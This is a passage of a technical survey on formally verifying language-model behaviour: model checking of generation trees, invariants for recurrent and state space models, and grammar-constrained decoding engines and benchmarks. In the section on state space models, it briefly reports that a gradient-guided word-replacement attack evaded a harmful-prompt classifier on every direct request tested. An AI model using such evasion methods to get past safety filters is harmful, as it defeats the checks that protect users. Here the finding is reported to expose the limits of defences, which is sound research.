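A requirement can also concern the order of events during generation. Model checking, a branch of formal verification, checks such requirements by exploring a system's states and evaluating a logical formula on them. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies it to text generation with a tool called LLMchecker.

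LLMchecker unrolls generation from a short opening text for a fixed number of tokens. This gives a finite Markov chain, which is a set of states with a probability for each move between them. To keep the chain small, the tool adds tokens at each step from most to least probable, stopping when their total probability reaches α or when it has k tokens. All remaining probability goes to a single dead-end state. A small k can often be enough, since the three most probable tokens covered more than 90 percent of the probability on average for Google's Gemma models on 153 test prompts.

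A scoring function that the user supplies then attaches a number to each text, such as a score for how far it leans toward male or female terms. The requirement itself is a formula in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which combines conditions on states with operators for time and probability. For example,

P<0.05 (F gender > 0)

means that the probability of eventually reaching a text with a male-leaning score is below 5 percent. The letter F stands for "eventually", and G in its place would mean "always". The tool can also report the probability itself.

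For the opening "The player won because", Gross and colleagues examined the next five tokens with α = 0.8 and k = 15. Mistral-7B produced male-leaning text with probability 0.0365 and female-leaning text with probability 0.0030. In a separate test over three tokens, replacing "player" with "athlete" or "champ" gave clearly higher probabilities of male-leaning text than "contestant" or "jock". In a copyright test using the opening words of Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita*, Gemma-7B continued with text very close to the original with probability 0.33, compared with 0.06 for the smaller Gemma-2B.

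These numbers are exact for the truncated process, not for the full model. If the tool keeps 80 percent of the probability at each of five steps, 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, remains. The other 67 percent belongs to discarded paths whose scores are unknown. Mistral's true probability of male-leaning text is therefore at least 0.0365 and could be far higher. For the same reason, a result of zero would not show that the model has no bias.

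The follow-up by Spieker and colleagues, which tests a small manufacturing planner, supplies the missing half of the guarantee. They prove that

p_tree ≤ p_model ≤ p_tree + p_cut

where p_tree is the probability of the event in the truncated tree, p_model is the model's true probability and p_cut is everything the truncation removed. The reasoning is the same as for BEAVER's bounds, since in the worst case all of the removed probability belongs to the event.

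The interval accounts for possible outputs that a test score can miss. A version of the planner trained on 15 percent of the data got every test case right, yet on average 9.3 percent of its probability lay in the removed branches, which greedy decoding never follows but random sampling sometimes does. For the version trained on 70 percent of the data, the average probability of a well-formed plan was between 0.974 and 1. No plan left in that version's tree put the manufacturing phases in the wrong order. Such plans could still occur in the removed branches, but the theorem limits their average probability to at most 2.6 percent.

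### Models that choose actions in a small world

The guarantee can cover runs of any length if the state belongs to an environment instead of the text. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, by Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), models the environment as a Markov decision process, which specifies its states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of what each action leads to. For each state the language model can reach, it receives a prompt describing that state and replies with an action. It has no memory of earlier moves, and a fixed random seed makes it always choose the same action in the same state. A few dozen or a few hundred calls can therefore establish which action it takes in each of these states, and the model checker Storm then computes the probability of an accident over runs of any length.

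One of the environments is a frozen lake of 4 × 4 cells, where a player who tries to move in one direction often slips sideways. Four of the five small open models fell into the water with a probability between 0.96 and 0.98. Gross and colleagues report a probability of 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, meaning by trial and error in the environment. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model had a probability of zero, but it could reach only four states, and any route to the goal passes through at least seven. It therefore satisfies the safety property but fails the liveness property, because it can never reach the goal.

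Few people have extended this approach to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found only one study in its collection that treats safety as a probability, and none that applies PCTL model checking to agents' plans. That study, *ProbGuard* (2025), estimates a Markov chain from recorded runs, so its guarantee holds only within a chosen margin of error and at a chosen confidence level.

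### Limits

Length is the most serious problem. Suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.9 at every step, which is high for ordinary prose. The most probable beginning of a response then has a probability of 0.03 after 32 tokens and less than 0.001 after 66. If every answer ran to 100 tokens, BEAVER would reach that tolerance without completing any of them. It could still classify the prompt as risky if enough violations appeared early, but it could never classify it as safe, because its lower bound would remain zero.

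More computation reduces this problem only slowly. When Wadhwa and colleagues lowered the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 for Qwen3-4B on secure code, the number of undecided prompts fell from 176 to 99 out of 300, but the average number of forward passes per prompt rose from 219 to 6,126. LLMchecker took more than 13 hours to check five tokens of output from Mistral-7B for the opening about the player. Statistical tests of the whole output distribution have a similar problem. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives a test of whether a model's distribution is close to a known one, and the number of samples it needs rises almost in proportion to the number of strings up to a cutoff length.

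Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, are especially difficult to handle. Wadhwa and colleagues sample 50 chains per prompt and bound only the short answer that follows each one. For one such model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, 49 percent of the chains whose draft code passed the security check led to an answer certified risky. In the cases the team inspected, the draft had stopped before the insecure line. The bounds are certain for each sampled chain, but they don't cover unsampled chains.

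The intervals are also too wide to certify that a harm is rare. For Qwen3-4B on secure code at a tolerance of 0.001, the upper and lower bounds were 0.25 apart on average. To certify fewer than one violation per million answers, a verifier would have to reduce the unresolved probability to below one in a million, and none of these experiments came near that. Even with that guarantee, a service that gives a billion answers could produce up to a thousand violations.

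Every bound also depends on its oracle. Whether code is secure is undecidable in general, so the secure code task checks for a list of known bad patterns instead, and code with a flaw outside the list counts as safe. An oracle can also reject harmless text. In several experiments, Nazeri and colleagues define harm by a list of forbidden terms, so an answer that used one of them in a warning would count as harmful. The choice of check can change the result considerably. Spieker and colleagues also tested a model that writes molecules as text. Over the 90 prompts that produced at least one chemically valid molecule, the average probability of a complete output was 0.248, but that of a valid molecule was only 0.084.

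Finally, the results for one distribution of prompts apply only to that distribution. Wadhwa and colleagues generated their privacy prompts from one persona, 20 optional instructions and 50 email requests, for a total of 10,000 prompts. If an attacker invents an approach outside this set, the certified 42 percent does not apply. The bounds also assume sampling at a temperature of 1, so an operator who changes the temperature has to run the verification again.

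## The case for models with a fixed-size state

Probability bounds weaken as answers get longer, and a transformer's growing context makes an invariant hard to state. One possible response is to use a model with a fixed-size state. Its memory has as many entries after ten thousand tokens as after ten, so a formula about those entries applies at every step. Recurrent networks have this property, and researchers have already proved invariants for small ones.

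### One copy of the network instead of many

The running example of Jacoby and colleagues is a recurrent network with a single memory unit. At step t it adds the input x_t to the stored value m_t and replaces a negative result with zero:

v_t = max(0, m_t + x_t), m_{t+1} = v_t, m_1 = 0

The output is v_t. For example, the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 give the outputs 0.5, 2, 1 and 0. The task is to prove that the output stays below 16 for five steps if every input lies between −3 and 3.

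Unrolling would solve this with five linked copies of the network.

Jacoby and colleagues build just one copy, the snapshot network, which stands for any single step. They turn the memory unit into an ordinary input m and add another input, t, for the step number. The network therefore grows by one neuron, however many steps the property covers. An invariant limits the values that m can take at step t. In the example it is

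m_t ≤ 3(t − 1)

A solver for networks without memory then answers two queries, each a search for values that would break the proof. The proof succeeds if the solver shows that no such values exist.

- **Invariant query:** with x between −3 and 3 and m at most 3(t − 1), can v exceed 3t?
- **Property query:** with the same limits and t between 1 and 5, can the output reach 16?

In this small case we can check everything by hand:

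1. At t = 1 the memory is 0, and 3(1 − 1) is also 0, so the invariant holds at the start.
2. Suppose that m_t ≤ 3(t − 1). Since x_t is at most 3, the sum m_t + x_t is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t. Replacing a negative sum with zero cannot take it above 3t, which is positive, so v_t ≤ 3t.
3. The network stores v_t as m_{t+1}, so m_{t+1} ≤ 3t = 3((t + 1) − 1). This is the invariant for the next step.
4. The output v_t is at most 3t, which is at most 15 during the first five steps. It never reaches 16.

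The bound is exact, because an input of 3 at every step gives the outputs 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, and the sixth would be 18. The invariant holds at every step, but the property is guaranteed only for a fixed number of steps because the stored value can keep growing. Fixing the number of entries in the state doesn't by itself limit how large they get.

The snapshot network also allows some situations that never occur. For instance, the solver may try m = −5, although the real memory is never negative. A proof is still sound because it covers the real cases as well as the extra ones.

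### Searching for the bounds

To find invariants automatically, Jacoby and colleagues fix their form in advance:

α_l (t − 1) ≤ m_t ≤ α_u (t − 1)

The search then only has to find the two numbers α_l and α_u. For the upper bound in the example, α_u = 2 fails the invariant query because an input of 3 at the first step gives 3. With α_u = 4, the invariant holds but is too weak, since it allows a memory of 16 at step five and therefore an output of 19. Any value from 3 to just under 3.25 works. The algorithm uses binary search, raising α_u when the invariant query fails and lowering it when the property query fails.

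Layers with several memory units are harder because each unit can affect all the others at the next step, so loosening the bound on one unit can invalidate the bound on another. Jacoby and colleagues use an optimization solver to choose all of a layer's bounds together, and work through the network layer by layer.

### Results on speaker recognition

The team tested their tool, RnnVerify, on six networks that identify which of 20 people is speaking. Each network has about 220 neurons, including 2 to 8 memory units. The team took 25 random inputs, held each one constant over time, and varied the length from 2 to 20 steps, which gave 2,850 queries. For each query, RnnVerify checked whether changing the input numbers by up to 0.01 at every step could make the second-ranked speaker overtake the first.

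RnnVerify proved that this was impossible in 1,919 cases, or 67 percent, and left the other 931 undecided. The median time was 5.4 seconds and the longest about 95 minutes. To compare it with RNSVerify, a tool based on unrolling, the team trained a smaller network that both tools could process. On a query covering 180 steps, RnnVerify took 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours.

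The method's success depended heavily on the network. The table gives the number of proofs out of 25 at four of the lengths.

| Memory units | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 in each of two layers | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| 4, then 2 in the next layer | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| 4 in each of two layers | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
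| 8 in one layer | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Jacoby and colleagues attribute the decline with length to the form of the invariant, whose bounds grow in proportion to t while the real values usually do not. But with eight units in one layer, most proofs already fail at three steps. Without unrolling, the solver has no extra copies of the network to process, but it still needs tight enough bounds, and these were hard to find even for a memory of eight numbers.

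### Recurrent-network verifiers up to 2026

Many other verifiers propagate sets instead of looking for an invariant. They start with a region that contains every permitted input, compute a region that contains every memory the network could have after one step, and repeat. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) does this with polyhedra for speech models built from LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what the memory keeps. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) uses star sets, which are regions described by a center, a list of directions and a condition on how far to go in each.

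These regions usually contain some impossible values, and this error can carry over from each step to the next. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) reduce the error by choosing influential neurons whose input could be negative or positive and treating the two cases separately. They tested networks with up to 128 memory units on sequences of up to 45 steps, and LSTMs with up to 32 units on at most 7 steps. On a 16-unit network that reads handwritten digits as pen strokes, the method without splitting eventually failed on all 50 test sequences as the permitted change to the input grew. Splitting cases made 20 of these proofs succeed at 30 steps, but only 5 at 45.

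An example by Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, shows how an invariant can avoid this accumulation. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and the memory z starts at 0. Each step computes

y₁ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), y₂ = x₁ + x₂, z := max(0, z + y₁ − y₂)

When x₁ is not negative, x₂ − x₁ cannot exceed x₂ + x₁, so y₁ is never larger than y₂. Therefore z stays at 0, and "z = 0" is an inductive invariant for runs of any length. Interval arithmetic cannot prove this because it bounds y₁ and y₂ separately. It allows y₁ to be as high as 1 while y₂ is as low as 0, so its upper bound on z rises by 1 at every step.

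The tool by Hosseini and colleagues looks for such invariants in two ways. It can start from the initial states and keep adding the states that follow, until a step adds nothing new. Or it can start from all states and apply the update repeatedly, until every state that remains satisfies the requirement. Either search may reach its step limit without an answer. They used the tool to verify properties that cover unlimited time for neural controllers in simulated environments.

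Text generation is further complicated because each output becomes part of the next input. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, analyze a numerical version of this loop. For a chosen number of steps, they compute exactly which states the network can reach, or work backward from a bad region to the starting states that lead to it. Their loop feeds back a list of numbers, whereas a language model feeds back a token chosen by a decoding rule.

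### The recurrence in a state space model

The older recurrent networks apply a nonlinear function to their memory at every step, which is a major source of the approximation error. State space models, a newer design that includes Mamba, use a linear update instead. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, write one layer as

h_t = gate(x_t) · h_{t−1} + inc(x_t)

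Here h_t is the layer's memory, a list of fixed length, and x_t is its input at step t. The matrix gate(x_t) determines how much of the old memory the layer keeps, and inc(x_t) is what it adds. A further function computes the layer's output from h_t and x_t. In Mamba the gate is a diagonal matrix, so once the inputs are known, each entry of the memory changes independently of the others. (Hybrid models that also contain attention layers bring back the growing cache.)

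Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, show how well this suits an inductive proof. For one entry h of a Mamba memory, the update in their version is

h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + (1 − a_t) c_t, where a_t = exp(−λΔ_t)

The constant λ is positive, and the model computes the positive timescale Δ_t and the target value c_t from the input. Since a_t always lies between 0 and 1, the new entry is a weighted average of the old entry and c_t. Suppose c_t always lies between −M and M. Then the invariant is

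|h_t| ≤ M

It holds at the start because h is 0. If it holds at one step, it holds at the next, because

|h_t| ≤ a_t |h_{t−1}| + (1 − a_t) |c_t| ≤ a_t M + (1 − a_t) M = M

With M = 2, for example, an old entry of 1.5, a target of −2 and a_t = 0.9 give a new entry of 1.15. The bound M does not grow with time, unlike 3(t − 1). Humphries and Midgley checked the induction in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

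The proof still needs a value of M that works for every input. Each block of the model begins with layer normalization, whose output stays within bounds set by the learned weights. Interval arithmetic carries these bounds forward to c_t. M therefore depends only on the weights, and the invariant holds for inputs of any length and content.

A bound on the memory does not say which tokens the model will pick, so a proof about text needs a more detailed invariant. Take again the rule that the model must never print a certain phone number, and suppose that the number has n digits with one token each. Let k be how many of its leading digits the text currently ends with. For each k from 0 to n − 1, one would look for a set S_k of permitted memories such that:

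1. After every permitted prompt, the memory lies in the set for the current k.
2. From any memory in S_k, every token that the decoding rule can pick leads to a memory in the set for the new k, unless it completes the number.
3. From any memory in S_{n−1}, the decoding rule never picks the last digit.

The "memory" includes every layer's entries and the few recent inputs that Mamba keeps for a short convolution. All of these have a fixed size, so a solver could in principle check each transition with one snapshot of the network. Greedy decoding might satisfy the third condition, but plain random sampling cannot. Finding the sets S_k would be the hard part, because they have to describe how thousands or millions of learned numbers relate to the next token.

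### Verification tools run on state space models

No tool found for this report has been used to verify text generation by a released state space language model. Hosseini and colleagues' formulation covers Mamba, but their experiments use only recurrent networks and networks without memory. Alsmann and Lange describe formal verification of state space models as largely unexplored, and they prove that the general question is undecidable when precision is unlimited.

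There are some results for small models, however. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, verifies a classifier for toxic comments with eight memory entries and a gate matrix A that never changes. An attacker may shift every number that represents a word by up to δ. At each step, the uncertainty about the memory obeys

r_t ≤ ‖A‖ r_{t−1} + δ‖B‖

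where r_t is half the width of the widest interval for a memory entry, B is the matrix that feeds in the input, and ‖·‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. If ‖A‖ is below 1, the uncertainty never exceeds δ‖B‖ / (1 − ‖A‖), however long the text. Thapliyal calls this the exact threshold for certification, but it is only a sufficient condition. A matrix whose only nonzero entry is a 2 off the diagonal has ‖A‖ = 2, yet it forgets every input after two steps.

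Thapliyal trained one classifier with a penalty that kept ‖A‖ at 0.999 and another without the penalty, whose ‖A‖ ended up at 1.091. Over 64 tokens, the formula limits the uncertainty to about 62δ‖B‖ for the first and about 2,900δ‖B‖ for the second. At δ = 0.0001, the tool certified 59 percent of the correctly classified comments with the penalty and 41 percent without it. At δ = 0.001, the figures were 26 percent and 0.3 percent.

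The smaller of these shifts is less than the average effect of a typo, so the certificates do not cover ordinary rewording. Thapliyal built a larger classifier to detect harmful prompts, but it has no such proof. An attack that replaced words using the classifier's gradients evaded it on every direct harmful request tested. The exact calculation also does not extend to Mamba, whose gate depends on the input.

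Humphries and Midgley did apply their method to Mamba blocks, in two small models that predict price changes from one day of stock market data. Each model has 4,096 memory entries in its two blocks. Besides bounding the memory, they prove how far it can move when the input changes slightly. Let η be the largest change in c_t, and suppose the timescales of the original and changed runs never differ by more than a factor r. The gap e_t between the two memories then satisfies

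|e_t| ≤ a_t |e_{t−1}| + (1 − a_t) E, where E = η + 2M(r − 1)

This is again a weighted average, so if the runs start from the same memory, the gap never exceeds E. If the timescales differ by at most 10 percent and c_t does not change, the gap stays below 0.2M at every length. Humphries and Midgley also prove that, for small changes, no bound based on the same information could be much more than twice as tight.

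The result is much weaker for a whole block. The certified limit on how far the output can move was 300,000 to 3.2 million times the largest effect that gradient attacks found. The true worst case may be larger than what the attacks found, but most of the gap comes from assuming the worst case at each stage of the block separately. A bound calculated around one known input was at most 12.7 times the attack's effect for sufficiently small changes, but it does not cover every input.

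*Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (2026), which uses Mamba to control machines, encounters a similar difficulty. A stability proof for the whole network must handle convolutions, changing timescales and products of several computed quantities, and the paper leaves the full proof to future work. Humphries and Midgley likewise certify each block separately and do not combine the results into a guarantee for the whole model. Their proofs also assume exact arithmetic. In a common 16-bit number format, some values of a_t round to exactly 1, and the computed update is then no longer the weighted average that the induction depends on.

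## The case for enforcing the invariant during decoding

To prove that a model never prints a certain phone number, a verifier has to show that the network never picks the last digit after the others. A fourth group of researchers avoids this by placing a small program between the network and the decoding rule. Before each choice, the program removes every forbidden token, such as that last digit. The network stays unverified and can assign any probabilities, but the whole loop has an inductive invariant because the program makes every step preserve it.

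This technique is called constrained decoding. Its invariant is that the text so far is a completable prefix, meaning that at least one continuation would make it satisfy the rule. The continuation can be empty, so a text that already satisfies the rule also counts.

### From a rule to a token mask

The rule must define exactly which texts it permits. This set is a formal language, here called L. One way to define L is with a regular expression, a pattern such as [0-9]+ for "one or more digits". A program can compile the pattern into a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads each character. The automaton for [0-9]+ needs only two states, one before the first digit and one after it.

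A finite automaton cannot check brackets nested to arbitrary depth, because it would have to remember an unlimited number of open brackets. JSON and most programming languages therefore need a context-free grammar, which is a list of replacement rules such as S → ( S ). The grammar compiles into a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack that stores open brackets and removes the most recent one when it is closed.

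The token mask lists the tokens that keep the text completable. If x is the text so far, the definition that Hua, Su and colleagues (2026) give in *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* comes to two conditions:

- The mask allows a token with the characters b exactly when some continuation y makes x b y a text in L.
- The mask allows the end-of-sequence token exactly when x itself is in L.

Generation then runs as follows:

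```
text := empty
state := initial state of the automaton
repeat:
    scores := forward_pass(prompt followed by text)
    mask := tokens allowed in this state
    score of every token outside the mask := −∞
    token := decoding_rule(softmax(scores))
    if token is end-of-sequence: return text
    text := text followed by token
    state := state after reading the token's characters
```

Since exp(−∞) is 0, each excluded token gets a probability of exactly zero, and softmax renormalizes the others. If p is the model's original distribution, an allowed token v now has the probability

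q(v) = p(v) / (sum of p(w) over all allowed tokens w)

This changes how likely whole texts are relative to each other, which may affect accuracy.

### A bracket grammar with five tokens

A grammar with the two rules S → x and S → ( S ) permits x, (x), ((x)) and so on. Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens: "(", "x", ")", "))" and an end token. The token "))" covers two grammar symbols. The automaton puts each opening bracket on its stack and removes one for each closing bracket.

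| Text so far | Brackets on the stack | Allowed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | "(" and "x" |
| ( | 1 | "(" and "x" |
| (x | 1 | ")" |
| ((x | 2 | ")" and "))" |
| ((x) | 1 | ")" |
| ((x)) | 0 | end |

Suppose that after "((x" the model gives "))" a probability of 0.6, ")" 0.3 and the other three tokens 0.1 in total. The mask leaves the two closing tokens, and renormalizing gives them 2/3 and 1/3. If the model gives the same probabilities after "(x", the mask leaves only ")", so the decoding rule has to pick it even though the model gave "))" twice the probability.

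The grammar's next symbol is a closing bracket after both "(x" and "((x", so looking one symbol ahead doesn't distinguish the two cases. A program that checked only the first symbol of each token would allow "))" after "(x", producing "(x))", which has no valid continuation. A program that allowed only tokens with a single grammar symbol would keep the output valid, but it would ban "))" everywhere. The model would then have to write the brackets one at a time, which may be rare in its training data.

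Real vocabularies contain many such tokens. *LLGuidance*, by Moskal, Nori and colleagues, gives an example from the tokenizer of Meta's Llama models, in which a closing quotation mark, a colon and an opening quotation mark form a single token. Choosing that token ends a field name in JSON and begins its value. *Constrained decoding with weighted automata* describes a token of 16 hyphens, which Python reads as 16 minus signs. A parser has to process all 16 to decide whether the token is valid.

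The mismatch also gives the model several ways to write the same text, such as "))" as one token or two. *Grammar-as-a-Drafter* (2026) describes a small Qwen model indenting a line of JSON. Its tokenizer normally encodes the start of the indentation as one token of three spaces, but the model scored a single space slightly higher, at 16.88 against 16.63. Greedy decoding under the mask chose the single space, continued with shorter tokens and used about 40 percent more tokens overall.

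### Why every returned text obeys the rule

Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that this loop is sound, meaning that every text it returns is in L. The proof is an induction over the steps:

1. The text is empty at the start. The empty text is completable as long as L contains at least one text.
2. Suppose the text x is completable before a step. The decoding rule cannot pick an excluded token, because those have probability zero. If it picks a token with the characters b, the first condition on the mask guarantees that x b has a continuation in L, so the new text is completable as well.
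3. If the decoding rule picks the end-of-sequence token, the second condition guarantees that x is in L.

The argument doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it holds for transformers and state space models of any size, even a model trained to break the rule. It also holds for outputs of any length, and for both greedy decoding and random sampling.

It also solves the phone number problem. Let L be the set of all texts that don't contain the number. The mask then excludes only tokens that would complete the number, and a finite automaton that counts the matched digits can compute it. The proof covers only the number as written in the rule, so the model could still spell it out in words.

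The invariant also ensures that the mask never becomes empty, provided that every character, or every byte that encodes part of one, is a token by itself. If a completable text is in L, the mask allows the end token. Otherwise the text has a continuation in L, and the mask allows the token for the first character or byte of that continuation. The output may still never end, since a model could keep opening brackets forever.

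Other filters can still leave the decoding rule with no token to pick. One that operators often use is top-k sampling, which considers only the k most probable tokens. In *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*, Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026) asked GPT-2 for a number between 0 and 1, took its 200 most probable tokens at each step, and then discarded those that did not fit the format. With a probability of about 0.43, generation reached a text such as "0.7" after which none of the 200 tokens fitted. They fix this by going back one token, permanently banning the choice that led to the dead end, and continuing from there. As bans accumulate over repeated runs, the probability of such an error falls toward zero.

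Iturbide and colleagues also write an invariant directly into their generation loop. Let P(u) be the probability that the output begins with the token sequence u:

P(empty) = 1

P(u followed by w) = P(u) · q(w after u)

Here q is the distribution after all masks. The invariant, P(u) > 0, holds at the start, where P is 1. Each step preserves it because the loop can only pick a token with positive probability under q, and the product of two positive numbers is positive. Iturbide and colleagues also prove that the loop can return u exactly when P(u) multiplied by the probability of ending there is positive.

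Under plain random sampling, every token sequence is possible, so the invariant "the text has positive probability" excludes nothing. With the exact mask and no top-k filter, it is equivalent to "the text is completable". If a prefix u is completable, so is each of its beginnings. The mask has therefore allowed every token in u, and P(u) is positive. If u is not completable, the mask has excluded at least one of its tokens, so P(u) is zero.

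### When the check is only approximate

An exact mask is not always available. Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ChopChop*, separate the errors an approximate check can make. They write a rule as a condition Φ on texts, and define a prefix ω as completable if there is a text ω′ for which Φ(ωω′) holds. In their terms a monitor is a program that accepts or rejects each prefix, and they define four properties:

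- A monitor is sound if every prefix it accepts is completable.
- A monitor is complete if it accepts every completable prefix.
- Constrained decoding is sound if every text it returns satisfies Φ.
- Constrained decoding is complete if it can return every text that satisfies Φ with a probability above zero.

For the bracket grammar, a monitor is unsound if it accepts "(x))" and incomplete if it rejects all text with more than three open brackets.

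The algorithm in *ChopChop* keeps a list of candidate texts, so it can go back to an earlier one after a dead end. It also checks Φ on each finished text before returning it. This gives the first lemma, that constrained decoding is sound if the check on finished texts is sound, even when the monitor is not. An unsound monitor wastes time on prefixes that have no valid completion but never causes an invalid output.

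Completeness depends on the monitor. Nagy and colleagues prove that with a complete monitor, every valid text that ordinary top-k sampling could produce remains possible and is at least as likely as before. The same holds for top-p sampling, which draws from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. A complete monitor never discards the beginning of a valid text, so removing other options cannot make that text less likely. The lemma does not extend to deterministic beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable texts. When the monitor discards one of them, another takes its place and may displace the text that the search would otherwise have returned.

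A monitor can be both sound and complete for context-free grammars, but not for type-correct programs in the part of TypeScript that Nagy and colleagues tested.

### From PICARD to XGrammar-2

The obvious way to compute a mask is to run the parser on every token in the vocabulary at every step. According to *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026), the worst-case computation for an arbitrary grammar is proportional to the vocabulary size times n³, where n is the length of the text. Much of the work on constrained decoding has gone into avoiding this computation.

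According to *Weave of Formal Thought* (2026), PICARD introduced decoding guided by an incremental SQL parser in 2021. In 2022, Synchromesh used constraints to make code generation more reliable. In 2023, Outlines began compiling rules into finite automata and computing the masks in advance, and Microsoft released its Guidance library. Moskal and colleagues credit OpenAI with bringing the technique into the mainstream in August 2024, when its API began to enforce user-supplied formats.

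XGrammar, released in November 2024, brought this kind of preparation to pushdown automata. For each state of the grammar, it sorts the vocabulary in advance into tokens that are always valid, tokens that are never valid, and tokens whose validity depends on the rest of the stack (Li, Dong and colleagues, *XGrammar-2*, 2026). In the bracket grammar, after an x inside brackets, ")" is always valid, "(" and "x" are never valid, and "))" depends on the stack. Only the tokens that depend on the stack need a check during generation.

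The engine llguidance, which Microsoft Research developed between 2023 and 2025, stores the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch. Moskal and colleagues illustrate this with the rule [0-9]+ and 12 tokens: a, ab, an, and, ant, 1, 10, 103, 108, 1e, 1e1 and 1e2. When the parser rejects "a", the engine skips all five tokens that begin with it. The engine covers the whole vocabulary with six single-character checks and allows only 1, 10, 103 and 108. A fast first stage groups characters into units such as names and numbers, so the full parser handles at most 1 percent of the token checks.

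With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, llguidance takes about 50 microseconds per mask on average. The documentation for llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, gives 0.5 milliseconds for the 99th percentile and 20 milliseconds for the slowest case. The CPU can compute the mask while the GPU runs the forward pass, so masking adds almost no delay unless it takes longer than the pass. Moskal and colleagues put the time available for computing the mask at 0.1 to 10 milliseconds.

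Preparation time matters when the grammar changes with every request, as it does for agents with different sets of tools. XGrammar-2 compiles such grammars in about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for the original XGrammar. In tests by Li and colleagues, generation with XGrammar-2 took at most 6 percent longer than unconstrained generation. MLC's *XGrammar-2* (2026) lists SGLang, vLLM and TensorRT-LLM, all widely used for serving models, among the systems that include it.

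The newest method removes the per-token checks. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for each token, a finite automaton can recognize exactly the parser stacks that allow it. For "))" in the bracket grammar, these are the stacks with at least two open brackets. The method merges the automata for all tokens into one, which needs only one read of the stack per step to produce the complete mask, whatever the vocabulary size. It computed masks up to 700 times faster than earlier engines on programming languages and up to 30 times faster on JSON. Preparing a complex grammar can be slow, but users can share the results.

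An engine can also rewrite a grammar to speed up decoding. Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars for the same language always produce identical masks, so a rewrite that preserves the language cannot affect soundness. Equivalent grammars can differ greatly in the work they require. For the language of all strings of a's and b's, one grammar needs a constant amount of work per token, while another makes the parser's records grow by an amount proportional to t² at step t.

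Sometimes a grammar has to change during generation, for example when a program declares a new variable that later lines may use. Hua and colleagues update the parser's state without rereading the whole text, which made the median update about 11 times faster. They only add rules, which preserves the invariant because any continuation that was valid before is still valid under the larger grammar. Removing a rule could leave the existing text without any valid continuation.

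### What has to be trusted

With the soundness proof, we have to trust a few simpler parts instead of the network. One is the table that maps tokens to characters. If it omits the space at the start of a token, the program checks a different text from the one the user receives. The grammar also has to express what the user wants. A JSON grammar guarantees matching brackets but not correct facts, and *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) excludes termination and the meaning of the generated program from its guarantee.

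The program that computes the masks must be correct too, and tests on JSON Schema show how difficult that is. JSON Schema is a language for specifying the fields, types and limits of JSON data, and an engine has to translate each schema into its own constraints. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested six systems on schemas from a collection of nearly 10,000, most of them from real software. They generated one output per schema with each system, using Llama 3.2 1B for the open-source engines, and checked whether it was valid. Ideally they would have checked whether each engine allows exactly the texts that a schema permits, but there can be infinitely many. The table gives the percentage of schemas with a valid output.

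| Schemas | No constraint | Guidance | llama.cpp | XGrammar | Outlines | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 95 | 89 |
| GitHub, easy | 65 | 86 | 75 | 79 | 59 | 29 |
| GitHub, medium | 38 | 69 | 57 | 52 | 29 | 12 |
| GitHub, hard | 13 | 41 | 39 | 28 | 3 | 9 |

Some of these failures have causes other than errors in the masks. Outlines, for example, often exceeded the 40-second time limit. OpenAI's service, which used a different model, refused 91 percent of the hard schemas but returned valid output for all those it accepted. XGrammar accepted 69 percent of them but returned valid output for only 41 percent of those it accepted. These figures date from January 2025. By May of that year, OpenAI had switched to llguidance, which increased its coverage. Simpler schemas now cause few problems. MLC reports that all of XGrammar-2's outputs matched the schema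 on a standard set of tool calls.

Geng and colleagues also used the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 categories of features. XGrammar failed to compile a schema in only 3 categories, but it allowed some invalid data in 38. Guidance failed to compile a schema in 25 and allowed invalid data in 1. When a schema fails to compile, the user knows there is no guarantee, but an ignored constraint goes unnoticed. For example, according to the company .txt, if a schema requires a date beginning with 2026, many engines, including XGrammar, enforce the date format but silently ignore the year.

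A newer test, in Picard's *Comparing the Quality of Structured Generation Engines*, ran three engines over 5,047 schemas and directly compared their masks at 431,966 positions. When the engines disagreed about a token, the test continued from that token with an engine that had allowed it, then validated the finished text. A valid text proved that rejecting the token was wrong, and the test counted an invalid text as a false acceptance.

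| Engine | Schemas it could not compile | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| llguidance 1.6.1 | 424 | 429 | 1,470,773 |
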